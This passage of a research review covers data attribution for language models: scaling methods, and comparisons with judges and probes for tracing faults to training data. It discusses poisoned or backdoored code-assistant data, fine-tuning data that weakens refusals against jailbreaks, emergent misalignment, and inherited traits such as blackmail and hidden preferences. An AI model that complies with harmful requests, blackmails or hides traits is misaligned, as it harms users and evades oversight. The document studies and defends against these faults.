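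These shortcuts lose some accuracy, and it is hard to measure how much. In one test, the researchers used the compressed gradients to predict which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. A problem that the model newly solved scored higher than one that it did not 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using six or eight blocks instead of four improved this only slightly. This accuracy is useful for filtering a large dataset, where errors are tolerable, but it would be a weak basis for identifying the example that caused a particular fault.

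### Software

Until recently, researchers often had to write their own code to use the better methods. Bergson, an open-source library led by the research organisation EleutherAI, includes what Quirke and colleagues describe as the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. It can store gradients on disk and reuse them for many queries. It can also score each training example as it computes the gradient, then keep only the score. This allows uncompressed gradients on datasets of any size, but the library has to recompute them for each new set of queries.

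Bergson also makes MAGIC more practical. The backward pass needs the model's state at every step, in reverse order. Saving 10,000 states of a large model would take enormous disk space. Bergson can instead save a state about every 100 steps, then replay one 100-step stretch at a time, starting with the last. This needs a few hundred saved states at most and recomputes each step only about once.

Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, most of them related to biosecurity. They scored every token by how much it helped the model with a biosecurity test, removed the top 10%, and trained again. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens. The dataset is much larger than those in most retraining tests, but they trained the model with LoRA and report only one comparison.

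The newer library dattri-LLM focuses on speed. A layer's gradient can be stored exactly as either the full table or the lists a and g for each token, and the library estimates which form needs less computation for each layer and operation. For the GPT-2 layer above, the lists take up less space than the table if the text has fewer than about 614 tokens. Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM was, on average, 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

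They also ran it on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs. This was a speed test on 512 training sequences, or about 260,000 tokens. It shows that the calculation fits on the hardware, but it isn't evidence that anyone has searched the training data of a model that large.

Their accuracy tests used models with up to 7 billion parameters. On GPT-2, a formula that accounts for the AdamW optimiser reached a correlation of 0.845 with the results of leaving out single sequences, slightly above MAGIC's 0.833. But each model trained on just 512 short sequences in 16 steps. Such a short run is an easy test because errors have little time to build up.

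### Teaching a small model to imitate the scores

Another way to save compute is to train a small model to predict the gradient scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) first computed the similarity between the gradients of training examples and queries for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. It then trained a 68-million-parameter encoder (a model that turns a text into a list of numbers) to place two texts close together if their gradients were similar. After that, scoring a new example only required running the encoder.

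Influcoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra on the same 4-billion-parameter model and 18 times as fast as LoGra on a smaller model from the same family. With gradients from only 300 examples, it imitated the larger model's rankings better than the smaller models did. Including the time to train the encoder, it was faster after about 25,000 examples.

In one test, Kachler and colleagues hid 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones. On a scale where 1 means that all the toxic examples rank first, Influcoder scored 0.65 and *LESS*, the gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data, scored 0.66. The same kind of encoder without the special training scored 0.54, so Influcoder learned something from the gradients.

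Influcoder works much less well on data unlike the examples it learned from. This is a serious weakness for safety investigations, where the data that caused a fault may be unusual. It is also trained to imitate gradient similarities that leave out the curvature, so it learns to reproduce any errors they contain. It is better suited to repeated searches for a known type of example than to finding an unknown cause.

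### The forecast after two years

In June 2024, Cheng and colleagues forecast that accurate attribution on frontier models was two to five years away. That forecast has held up well on efficiency. In public research, TrackStar searched 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, and LoRIF later searched post-training data for a 70-billion-parameter model. Free software now supports most of the leading methods.

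Progress on accuracy is more mixed. There is now evidence, though mainly from GPT-2, that compression can preserve most of the accuracy of influence functions, but better tests have shown how much these functions get wrong. The accurate alternative, MAGIC, works for fine-tuning and short stretches of pre-training. The tail-patch test can be used to compare methods on large models, and Li and colleagues found that it mostly agreed with retraining on GPT-2 small. The two disagreed for the method that compares activations, so the test may not compare gradient methods fairly with simpler ones.

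None of these demonstrations combines a frontier model, its full pre-training data and a check by retraining. The forecast range opened in mid-2026 and runs to mid-2029, so the forecast could still prove right. Outsiders do not have the training data, and a company that does may have gone further without publishing. The prediction that attribution would become practical sooner for post-training already looks correct on cost.

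### Reinforcement learning and several stages

The large demonstrations of LoRIF cover supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of written answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse because the model produces the answers it learns from. Removing one problem from the training set changes the model slightly, so it then writes different answers to all the later problems. A formula that treats those answers as fixed leaves out this effect.

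Bergson can use a loss function from reinforcement learning, but the published example uses it to define the query. The researcher has a model answer the same prompt several times, and another model scores how strongly each answer shows the behaviour. In the query's gradient, each answer's weight is its score minus the average score. If four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 100, their weights are −25, −25, −25 and 75. Attribution can then look for data that makes answers like the fourth more likely relative to the others, instead of data that makes one exact sentence more likely. This works well for describing a behaviour that has no single correct wording, but the example does not test whether attribution works on a model that learned the behaviour through reinforcement learning.

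Influence functions assume that a model is trained on a single loss, which doesn't hold for models trained in several stages. Methods that follow the training run could in principle work across stages, but they need saved states from every stage. Quirke and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen have released only the final parameters, so outsiders can use these methods only on their own fine-tuning.

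A useful next test would need only a model with a few billion parameters, not a frontier model. Researchers could train it with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, use attribution to predict the effect of removing some of the fine-tuning data, and repeat both stages without that data. With a few dozen repetitions, they could find out whether the predictions still hold after reinforcement learning.

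## Does attribution find causes of bad behaviour that cheaper methods miss?

Even a developer who can run attribution may not need it to find the training data behind a fault. The developer can instead search for keywords, or score each document with a toxicity classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text. A language model judge can read each document and rate how likely it is to have taught the behaviour. Activation-based filters, such as Vector Filter, compare the model's activations on a document with a direction that represents the behaviour.

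These methods depend on what a document says or on how the model represents it. A gradient describes how training on the document would change the model. Gradients should therefore help most when the responsible documents look harmless, or when all the documents look equally bad. If the responsible documents are openly harmful and the rest are not, a judge should find them without gradients.

The fairest comparison uses every method to look for the cause of the same fault in a model, then retrains the model once per method, leaving out that method's top-ranked training examples. Retraining without the same number of randomly chosen examples provides a baseline.

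### A fault in real preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a comparison like this on OLMo 2 7B, an open model from Ai2. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied the stage of its training that used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 378,341 pairs of answers. DPO makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests when the prompt also included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. On 120 such prompts, 7.6% of its answers were harmful, while the version before DPO almost never gave a harmful answer. Nobody planted this fault, so it is a more realistic test of attribution than most.

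Xiao and Aranguri traced the fault using only the activations of the model before DPO. If a(p, r) is the average activation over an answer r to a prompt p, the change in the model's behaviour on p is

a(p, answer after DPO) − a(p, answer before DPO),

and the direction in which a training pair with prompt q pushes the model is roughly

a(q, accepted answer) − a(q, rejected answer).

They averaged the change in behaviour over 150 prompts that triggered the fault, then ranked every training pair by its cosine similarity to that average. The similarity is 1 if the pair pushes the model in exactly the same direction and −1 if it pushes in the opposite direction. As a check, they added the average direction to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to as much as 29% on prompts with formatting instructions, but hardly changed on the same kind of request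 without them.

They compared this ranking with two others. One used an adapted version of *LESS*, the gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data. The other used a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. For each ranking, they either removed the top pairs or switched their labels, so that the model learned to prefer the answer it had previously learned to avoid. They then repeated DPO and measured the share of harmful answers:

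| Change to the data | Random pairs | Gradients | Language-model judge | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Switch 3,000 | 7.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Switch 12,000 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Switch 30,000 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

The activation method gave the best results overall, cutting harmful answers by 63% through removal and by 78% through switching. Ranking all the pairs with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

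Its lead over the other methods is narrower than these figures suggest. Removing only 12,000 pairs chosen by gradients cut harmful answers by 59%, and both gradients and the judge beat activations when the researchers removed 3,000 pairs. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the results of removing random pairs ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, and the reported margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Switching 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful answers by about a third, so good selection does not explain all of the 78%. Switching that many labels also lowered the model's score on a maths benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%, while removing pairs caused no such drop.

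The judge did well because the cause was easy to see in the data, even though the fault was hard to notice in the model. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. A judge that looked for exactly this pattern might have done better still, although Xiao and Aranguri had little success when they added instruction-following to the original judge's rubric.

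Grouping the data by the model that wrote each answer worked better than any ranking of single pairs. The training answers came from 20 language models, and some had written far more than their share of the top-ranked accepted answers. When Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four most over-represented models, the share of harmful answers from the trained model fell by 85%, to 1.2%. They identified those four with a version of the activation method that scored each pair by its best match to any of the 150 prompts. When they used gradients or the judge to choose the groups, about 3% of answers were still harmful. A developer could act on this result more easily than on a list of 30,000 pairs, by no longer collecting answers from those models.

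### Finding a behaviour nobody specified

Xiao and Aranguri found this fault with a clustering method, without setting out to look for it. This partly answers the objection that attribution needs someone to name the behaviour first.

The method takes random samples of real user prompts and training pairs. For each prompt, it calculates how the model's answer changed during DPO and compares that change with the push from each training pair. This gives a table of cosine similarities, with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. A standard clustering algorithm then reorders the table so that similar rows are next to each other, as are similar columns. Two prompts end up close together if the same training pairs pushed the model towards its new answers to both.

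With 350 prompts and 350 pairs, several blocks stood out. In one, the model had learned to put section titles in bold, and in another, to give long replies to short greetings such as "Hi". A third block contained harmful prompts with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before DPO but answered afterwards. The training pairs in this block were contaminated and favoured compliance. Pairs that correctly favoured refusal had negative similarities with the same prompts.

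A person still had to look at the blocks and decide that only the third was dangerous. The method also needs the model from both before and after the training stage being studied, and few developers release both. It can only reveal behaviour that the sampled prompts elicit. A few hundred ordinary conversations could easily miss a fault with a rare trigger, or a goal that the model conceals until deployment.

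### Openly harmful examples

An experiment with deliberately bad data produced a much clearer ranking of the methods. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove, and the researchers retrained the model on the rest:

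| Method | Share of the financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC, the only gradient method, was hardly better than random removal. With 800 answers per model, the difference is only about one standard error. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the financial examples than the activation method did, but the model retrained after its removals gave twice as many misaligned answers. So the number of bad examples a method finds doesn't fully predict how much its removals will reduce misalignment, which is why retraining matters even when the researcher knows which examples are bad.

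The judge succeeded here because bad financial advice is easy to tell apart from ordinary conversation. Kowal and colleagues had also found that simple probes could compete with influence functions when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions.

CodeTracer, a tool for investigating insecure code completions, also works without gradients. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas built it for cases where someone has tampered with a coding assistant's fine-tuning data. The investigator has a report of one insecure completion and a copy of the fine-tuning data, but no gradients saved from training.

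CodeTracer first uses a language model to summarise what is unsafe about the completion, ignoring surface details such as variable names. It then searches the fine-tuning data for code with the same underlying logic and keeps the 500 closest matches. Finally, the language model checks whether each match contains the unsafe pattern described in the summary.

The researchers tested CodeTracer on more than a million Python files from public repositories, to which they had added a small number of harmful examples. It missed fewer than 3% of these examples, and the attack almost never succeeded once the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had traced. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar. CodeTracer stayed accurate when they increased the number of harmless files to eight million.

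The main uncertainty about CodeTracer is how often it would flag harmless files. Help Net Security points out that the three security mistakes in the test are common in ordinary code, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the harmless files in the test contain the same mistakes. An investigator trying to find who planted the bug needs to distinguish a planted file from one with an accidental mistake, and two files with the same insecure code could look identical to the judge.

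### When judging becomes expensive

CodeTracer's cost is low because its search step limits how much the judge has to read. A judge that read everything cost more than gradients in the OLMo 2 study, and Rosser and Lee found it the most expensive method to run, followed by EK-FAC.

The gap could be much larger for pre-training data. Judging 60 billion training passages would cost about $79 million at the OLMo 2 study's price of $500 for 378,341 pairs. A gradient index of the same data might take 3 million GPU-hours, according to the estimate based on LoRIF, or about $7.5 million at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Xiao and Aranguri assumed. These figures are very rough because pairs of answers are longer than most passages and judges are getting cheaper. But a developer could reuse the index to investigate other faults, while a judge would have to read the data again for each new question.

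A developer can avoid most of the judging by searching first, as CodeTracer does. This works if the responsible documents share something recognisable with the fault. But as the comparison with TrackStar showed, text search can miss passages that change a model's predictions. If the cause looks nothing like the fault, the search will discard it before the judge reads it.

### Choosing between bad examples

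A classifier that separates good data from bad may be much less useful when all the data is bad. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time on a separate set of questions.

The researchers wanted to know whether some examples contributed more than others. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and with WildGuard, a safety classifier that identifies harmful requests and answers. WildGuard correctly classed every example as unsafe, so they ranked the examples by how confident it was. They then removed 20% of the data and retrained the model 12 times for each condition, with different starting parameters and data orders:

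| Examples removed | Ranked by EK-FAC | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | About 40% misaligned | No significant change |
| Bottom 20% | Almost 55% misaligned | About 47% misaligned |

Removing a random 20% made almost no difference, so EK-FAC found real differences between examples that all looked harmful. The pattern also held for bad advice about cars and education. A simpler method that compares gradients without the curvature did almost as well. The 12 repetitions make this one of the more reliable comparisons, since a single retrained model's result could easily have changed by a few points by chance.

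The practical benefit was small, because a developer who removed the most influential fifth of the data would still have a model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Part of the effect also reflects how well the model learned to give bad career advice. A model trained on only the least influential 20% of examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

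WildGuard was also a fairly weak baseline. It wasn't designed to rank examples that are all harmful, and Paulo and colleagues think better baselines are possible. Even so, when they sorted the data into ten equal groups and trained on one group at a time, the groups that WildGuard ranked higher tended to produce more misaligned models, but the trend was mostly weaker than with attribution.

In another test, the researchers made half of the advice good. WildGuard could now change the rate of misalignment as much as EK-FAC could, and it was much better at telling bad advice from good. It would score a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for EK-FAC.

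EK-FAC did much better here than in Rosser and Lee's experiment, which also used a mixture of good and bad data. The query may explain some of the difference, because Paulo and colleagues contrasted more misaligned answers with less misaligned ones, as in the Bergson example. But the two studies also used different data and software, and nobody has tested these differences separately. A poor result from EK-FAC could therefore mean either that gradients are unsuited to the problem or that the researcher chose a poor query.

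Influence scores worked best for the model used to compute them. Scores from one model family still helped with another, but less. A classifier's scores are the same for every model, so they are easier to reuse but cannot capture differences in what each model learns from the same text.

### Data that looks harmless

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when no example contains anything harmful. Reddy and colleagues cite an experiment by Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson, who used gradients to choose 100 harmless-looking examples. After fine-tuning on these, the model complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions, which a toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag.

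In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to Tulu 3, the post-training dataset whose gradients they had compressed. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, and removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that matched best. As a rival, they asked a language model with 8 billion parameters to rate the safety of every example, and removed the worst 20%. They then fine-tuned three small models on each version of the data, three times each, and measured how often an automated jailbreak attack succeeded:

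| Model | All of the data | Judge's choices removed | Gradient method's choices removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter also beat random removal and He, Xia and Henderson's older gradient method. It had the best results against a second kind of attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The models' other abilities mostly stayed about the same. The reported improvement of "up to 22%" is relative to the original attack success rate. For Qwen, the success rate fell by about 11 percentage points, and more than a third of attacks still succeeded.

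This is good evidence that gradients can find something a general safety filter misses, but weaker evidence that no judge could find it. The judge's rubric covered unsafe content, from overtly harmful statements to financial advice without a disclaimer. It did not cover whether an example might make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. A judge that looked for habits such as answering without first considering whether to answer might have chosen different data.

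The examples that the gradient filter removed suggest possible questions for such a judge. The filter was more likely to remove maths solutions that contained Python errors, simple requests to write a function, and arithmetic word problems. It tended to keep solutions with explicit algebra. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of the examples in each of three maths collections, while the gradient filter removed 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2%, so the filter was responding to differences the judge did not detect. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. One could test them by removing only the examples with Python errors and retraining.

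They also used gradients to connect insecure code with emergent misalignment. In a misaligned version of Mistral Small, the gradients of insecure code were more similar than those of secure code to the gradients of the model's harmful answers in 86.5% of random comparisons. For a misaligned Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They did not retrain any models in this part of the study. Ordinary security software can often detect insecure code too, so the result matters mainly because it connects the code to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

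### When no filter works

Gradient-based methods and methods that need less compute can also both fail. In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee tested seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B showed after fine-tuning, including bolding text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning politically liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest for a behaviour, and retrained.

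For most of the behaviours, none of the judge, the probes, the activation methods or EK-FAC clearly beat removing documents at random. Removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". A keyword search would have found every document with the phrase, but deleting those documents would probably not have stopped the model from saying it either.

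The behaviours also appeared when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee think that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, as part of several assistant-like characters. Fine-tuning on almost any helpful answers could then bring out a whole character, including habits that the answers never show. It may also be that every document contributes a little. In either case, there would be no small set of documents to remove.

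Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusals, and removing the documents chosen by the judge or the probes reduced them. Adding the top 25% of those documents to the coding data restored the refusals. The judge and the probes were the most effective methods for this behaviour too, so gradient-based methods offered no advantage here either.

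The experiment used a scaled-down version of OLMo's fine-tuning, with only 1% of the original data. By the researchers' measure, the resulting model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. Some of what they counted as a new behaviour may therefore have been the model learning to stay on task. A full fine-tuning run might teach more behaviours that filtering could remove.

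### Traits inherited from another model

The hardest case for a judge is a trait that passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Developers often train a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, which is called distillation. The student can pick up unwanted traits along with useful skills.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied an extreme form of this, known as subliminal learning. For instance, if someone instructs a teacher model to prefer owls, a student model trained on the teacher's answers can acquire the preference even when those answers have nothing to do with owls. In two open models, the researchers found that a single direction added to the model's activations accounted for the effect. A reader searching the training documents for owls would find nothing, even though those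 documents caused the preference.

Distillation can also pass on traits that matter for safety. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy showed that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship could pass from teacher to student. The behaviour could still transfer after he filtered out the documents that obviously displayed it. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests several explanations. One is that the remaining answers still fit a kind of assistant the model knows from earlier training, so the model takes on that assistant's other traits too. This resembles Rosser and Lee's explanation for the habits they could not remove.

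Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (*GhostBusters*, November 2026) used gradients to look for inherited traits. They accept that language-model judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, and chose a test in which it is not. The test uses datasets from an earlier project, Phantom Transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary prompts. A second version of the data comes from a teacher without that preference.

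The most detailed results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written satirical account of the study, so the exact figures deserve some caution. According to Barlark, Gemma 3 12B was both the teacher and the student, and the four hidden preferences concerned Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The biased teacher produced 4,000 answers, each with a clean "twin".

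GradDiff could identify the preference without a description of it. It returned the themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. ActDiff, a similar method based on activations, returned themes that were less clearly related. Identifying the preference goes further than ranking documents, because an investigator who knows what the trait is can then search for it with other methods. The themes also suggest that the data contained some clues, since someone who already suspected a preference for the United Kingdom could have checked the spelling.

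The researchers then tested whether they could reduce a known preference. They replaced 1% of the biased teacher's answers with their clean twins, chose those answers in different ways, and measured how often the student mentioned the subject:

| How the researchers chose the 1% | Student's mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
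| SwapMagic, a new version of MAGIC | 31% |

This is the clearest case of a gradient-based method outperforming a judge. The method was MAGIC, and a less accurate one such as EK-FAC might not have done as well. The judge and MAGIC gave the strongest results when the researchers worked with documents they knew to be biased. The judge's disadvantage was largest when they could change only a few documents and had to choose the ones that mattered most.

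Replacing an answer usually worked better than deleting it. But replacement also helped when the researchers chose which answers to replace at random, so some of the benefit came from adding clean data. In practice, an investigator would rarely have a clean version of every suspicious document. They could have a different model answer the same prompts, but that model might introduce its own traits.

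Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported that the methods took a lot of time and compute and could be difficult to apply to frontier models. They also considered Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favourable test, because predicting the effects of small changes to the training run was unusually easy. Their first attempts in more realistic settings had negative results, though they did not have time to try many variations. The study therefore shows that gradients can find a subtle cause that a judge mostly misses, but only under conditions that suit the method.

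### When gradients have been worth using

Gradients have had an advantage in three cases where the text of the documents did not show which ones mattered: bad advice in which every example was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning data that weakened refusals, and the hidden preferences in *GhostBusters*. All three results involved retraining. However, the classifier in the bad-advice study and the judge in *Follow the Gradient* applied general standards of harm, so only *GhostBusters* shows gradients beating a method that was set up to look for the right thing.

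Methods that need less compute have matched or beaten gradients when the responsible examples looked different from the rest, as the contaminated preference pairs and the risky financial advice did. In these cases, influence functions would have used more compute than a probe, with no reliable gain. The exception is a fault that requires only a few removals. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 pairs, gradients did better than activations, though the judge did slightly better than both.

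When a developer knows a model has a fault, it makes sense to start with a search and a judge, or with a probe, then remove the data these find and retrain. If the fault survives, the developer can train on a narrow, apparently unrelated part of the data. If that also produces the behaviour, as it did with Rosser and Lee's coding problems, a better ranking of the same data is unlikely to help. Gradients are worth trying when the behaviour depends on something in the fine-tuning data that nobody can see.

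A stronger test would give a judge the examples that gradients had already flagged in other datasets, then measure how well it predicts which examples in a new dataset weaken refusals. If the judge could learn to recognise them, researchers might need attribution only to discover new kinds of harmful data, which they could then remove with filters that need less compute. If it could not, developers would have a good reason to run gradient methods on every important fine-tuning dataset.

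## Is attribution neglected, and who is able to do it?

People who call attribution neglected may mean that few researchers work on it, that few of those who do are trying to make AI safer, or that one more researcher or grant would change the outcome. The size of the field doesn't settle whether extra help would matter. Another researcher may add little to a small field if AI companies are about to build the same tools. If everyone in a crowded field avoids the same important problem, someone willing to work on it could still contribute a lot.

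### How many people work on it

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) contains estimates of how many full-time researchers work in most areas of AI safety. It covers the year to the end of November 2025 and lists papers and posts from each area:

| Research area | Full-time researchers | Papers and posts listed | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data attribution | 30–60 | 12 | Various academic groups |
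| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 | – |
| Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 | "Everyone, roughly" |
| Monitoring concepts, which includes probes | 50–100 | 11 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Data filtering | 10–50 | 4 | Anthropic, academics |

By these estimates, attribution has about a third as many researchers as reverse engineering, which fits the lack of attention that Cheng and colleagues noticed in 2024. But pragmatic interpretability has the same estimated number of researchers as attribution, and most of the other areas that Arb Research classes as interpretability have no more.

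The figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each area and does not explain how it got the staffing numbers. It collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, and posts on two forums. A language model helped sort more than 3,000 links, and people then checked the results and kept about 700. One reader found that three titles in an unrelated entry did not exist, although the links led to real work, and the entry now has the correct titles.

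This search method misses attribution papers that don't mention safety. The list of 12 leaves out MAGIC, the most accurate method of that year, as well as BLISS and Meta's MobileLLM-R1, which both used influence estimates to choose training data. Some relevant work also appears elsewhere in the review. For example, OpenAI's outputs include *Small-to-Large Generalization*, which is about whether data influences small and large models in the same way.

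Adding up the staffing figures would also count some researchers twice, because the entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" name the same ten people. The number of people who work on attribution for any purpose could easily exceed 60.

### Work aimed at safety

Safety became a more visible part of the field in 2026, when at least seven projects used attribution, or a probe-based method with the same aim, to study misbehaviour in language models. Xiao and Aranguri traced a fault in preference data, Kowal and colleagues introduced Concept Influence, and Habibi and colleagues studied refusals. Vetter and colleagues looked for the origins of emergent misalignment, Paulo and colleagues compared examples of bad advice, Reddy and colleagues filtered harmless-looking data, and Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda searched for inherited traits.

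Only two of the 12 titles that Arb Research lists for the previous year refer to alignment or unsafe data. This suggests growth, but the counts are too rough to measure it. Some work has a safety purpose that its title doesn't mention, such as the DATE-LM benchmark, which includes a test of filtering toxic examples. The count of seven projects is also a minimum.

Counting papers overstates the number of independent groups. Gonçalo Paulo and Louis Jaburi worked on both Concept Influence and the bad-advice study, and Jaburi also worked on the Bergson software. Rosser led both the study of inherited traits and the comparison of filters with Lee. Much of the safety work therefore comes from a few connected groups, including FAR.AI, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. University groups, such as those at Illinois and Toronto, have done much of the work on methods.

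Some researchers have also started working on attribution in reinforcement learning. Yuzheng Hu and colleagues proposed a method in *A Snapshot of Influence*, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) covers the limits of attribution in this setting.

### How much difference would one more person make?

Suppose, as a simple model, that progress in a field increases by the same amount every time the number of researchers, N, doubles. Progress then grows with the logarithm of N, and one more researcher adds an amount proportional to 1/N, which is larger in a smaller field.

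The midpoints of Arb Research's estimates are 45 people for attribution and 150 for reverse engineering, so one more person would add about 3.3 times as much to attribution, proportionally (150/45). This would be a good reason to join the smaller field if progress in both were equally valuable. Someone who thinks progress in reverse engineering reduces risk four times as much should still choose reverse engineering.

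How neglected attribution is also depends on whose work counts. If, hypothetically, 300 people work on it when we include company researchers who use it to select data, another person would add only half as much to attribution as to reverse engineering. Whether to include those researchers depends on whether their work also helps with safety. Faster gradient calculations help with both data selection and safety, but research on choosing data to improve maths scores does little to show why a model deceives people. The field could therefore be crowded overall and still have few people working on the questions that matter most for safety.

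### What funders ask for

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, did not list attribution among its priorities in early 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months and named 21 research areas. Seven of these areas were about making models more transparent, and they included probes, small models for testing interpretability methods, and interpretability benchmarks.

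Open Philanthropy gave priority to work within the 21 areas but expected to fund some outside them, so researchers could still apply with an attribution project. Such a project might also have qualified as an application of white-box techniques, which use access to a model's internals. This was one of the areas Open Philanthropy was most eager to fund, partly because it had seen few cases where interpretability beat methods that use only a model's outputs. An attribution researcher would have needed to show an advantage over simpler methods.

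Open Philanthropy also said that its list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew well and was not meant to rank research by importance. The omission is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered attribution and rejected it. It fits equally well with what Cheng and colleagues suspect, that people underestimate the field because they don't know about its recent progress.

In the longer guide published with the call, Open Philanthropy (2025) asks whether scheming is more likely to arise in pre-training, in post-training or while the model is working on a task. Attribution could help to answer this question, which the guide lists under theoretical research. A researcher could study it experimentally by changing the data at each stage and measuring deceptive behaviour.

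A single call doesn't show how funders in general treat attribution, especially since it closed before most of the work on emergent misalignment. Schmidt Sciences ran a separate call for safety research. Arb Research lists the UK's AI Security Institute as a funder of unlearning and of safeguards for open-weight models, but lists only academic groups for attribution. That attribution entry doesn't cover all current support. Rosser's project on post-training appears under Mathematics for Safe AI, a research area of the British government's funding agency ARIA, and Rosser also works on attribution at Google DeepMind.

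### Why companies might do the work anyway

Cheng and colleagues expect AI companies to invest in attribution because it would improve their products. A company could trace a false answer to the training examples behind it, or look for patterns across thousands of false answers. It could drop sources that mostly lead to poor answers and train a smaller model on the rest. It could give extra weight to examples that teach a skill its customers want, such as creative writing.

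Companies can use attribution internally much more easily than they could offer it to the public, because their researchers ask far fewer questions than customers would and already have access to the training data. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues thought attribution was not yet a priority for companies, largely because nobody had shown that it worked at scale. They expected this could change within two to three years, and named Anthropic as a likely funder.

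This would make outside researchers less useful for some projects than for others. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's guide, one reader argued that companies will develop a technique themselves if it improves their models, and if it doesn't, they may ignore outside research on it because the safety benefit is too uncertain. The comment was about other safety research, but the argument applies here too. The reader was not confident in it and later withdrew part of it.

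The same reader described an exception, a technique that companies would use if someone else made it work but would not develop themselves. Attribution for choosing training data doesn't fit, since companies already have good reasons to develop it, but attribution for tracing subtle faults might. A developer under commercial pressure can patch a fault without learning its cause, so it would have little reason to spend months developing a difficult method for finding that cause. If outside researchers showed that such a method found causes a judge missed, and made it easy to run, the developer would have much less reason not to use it.

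### What companies have disclosed

Several leading companies are interested enough in attribution to have published work on it. Researchers at Anthropic led the study of models with up to 52 billion parameters, and researchers at Google DeepMind worked on the search for inherited traits.

Meta used influence scores to choose data for MobileLLM-R1, which is the clearest published example of commercial use of attribution, but it was not investigating a fault. The DeepMind team came closer to a safety investigation of a commercial model when it searched Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning transcripts, though it did so without attribution.

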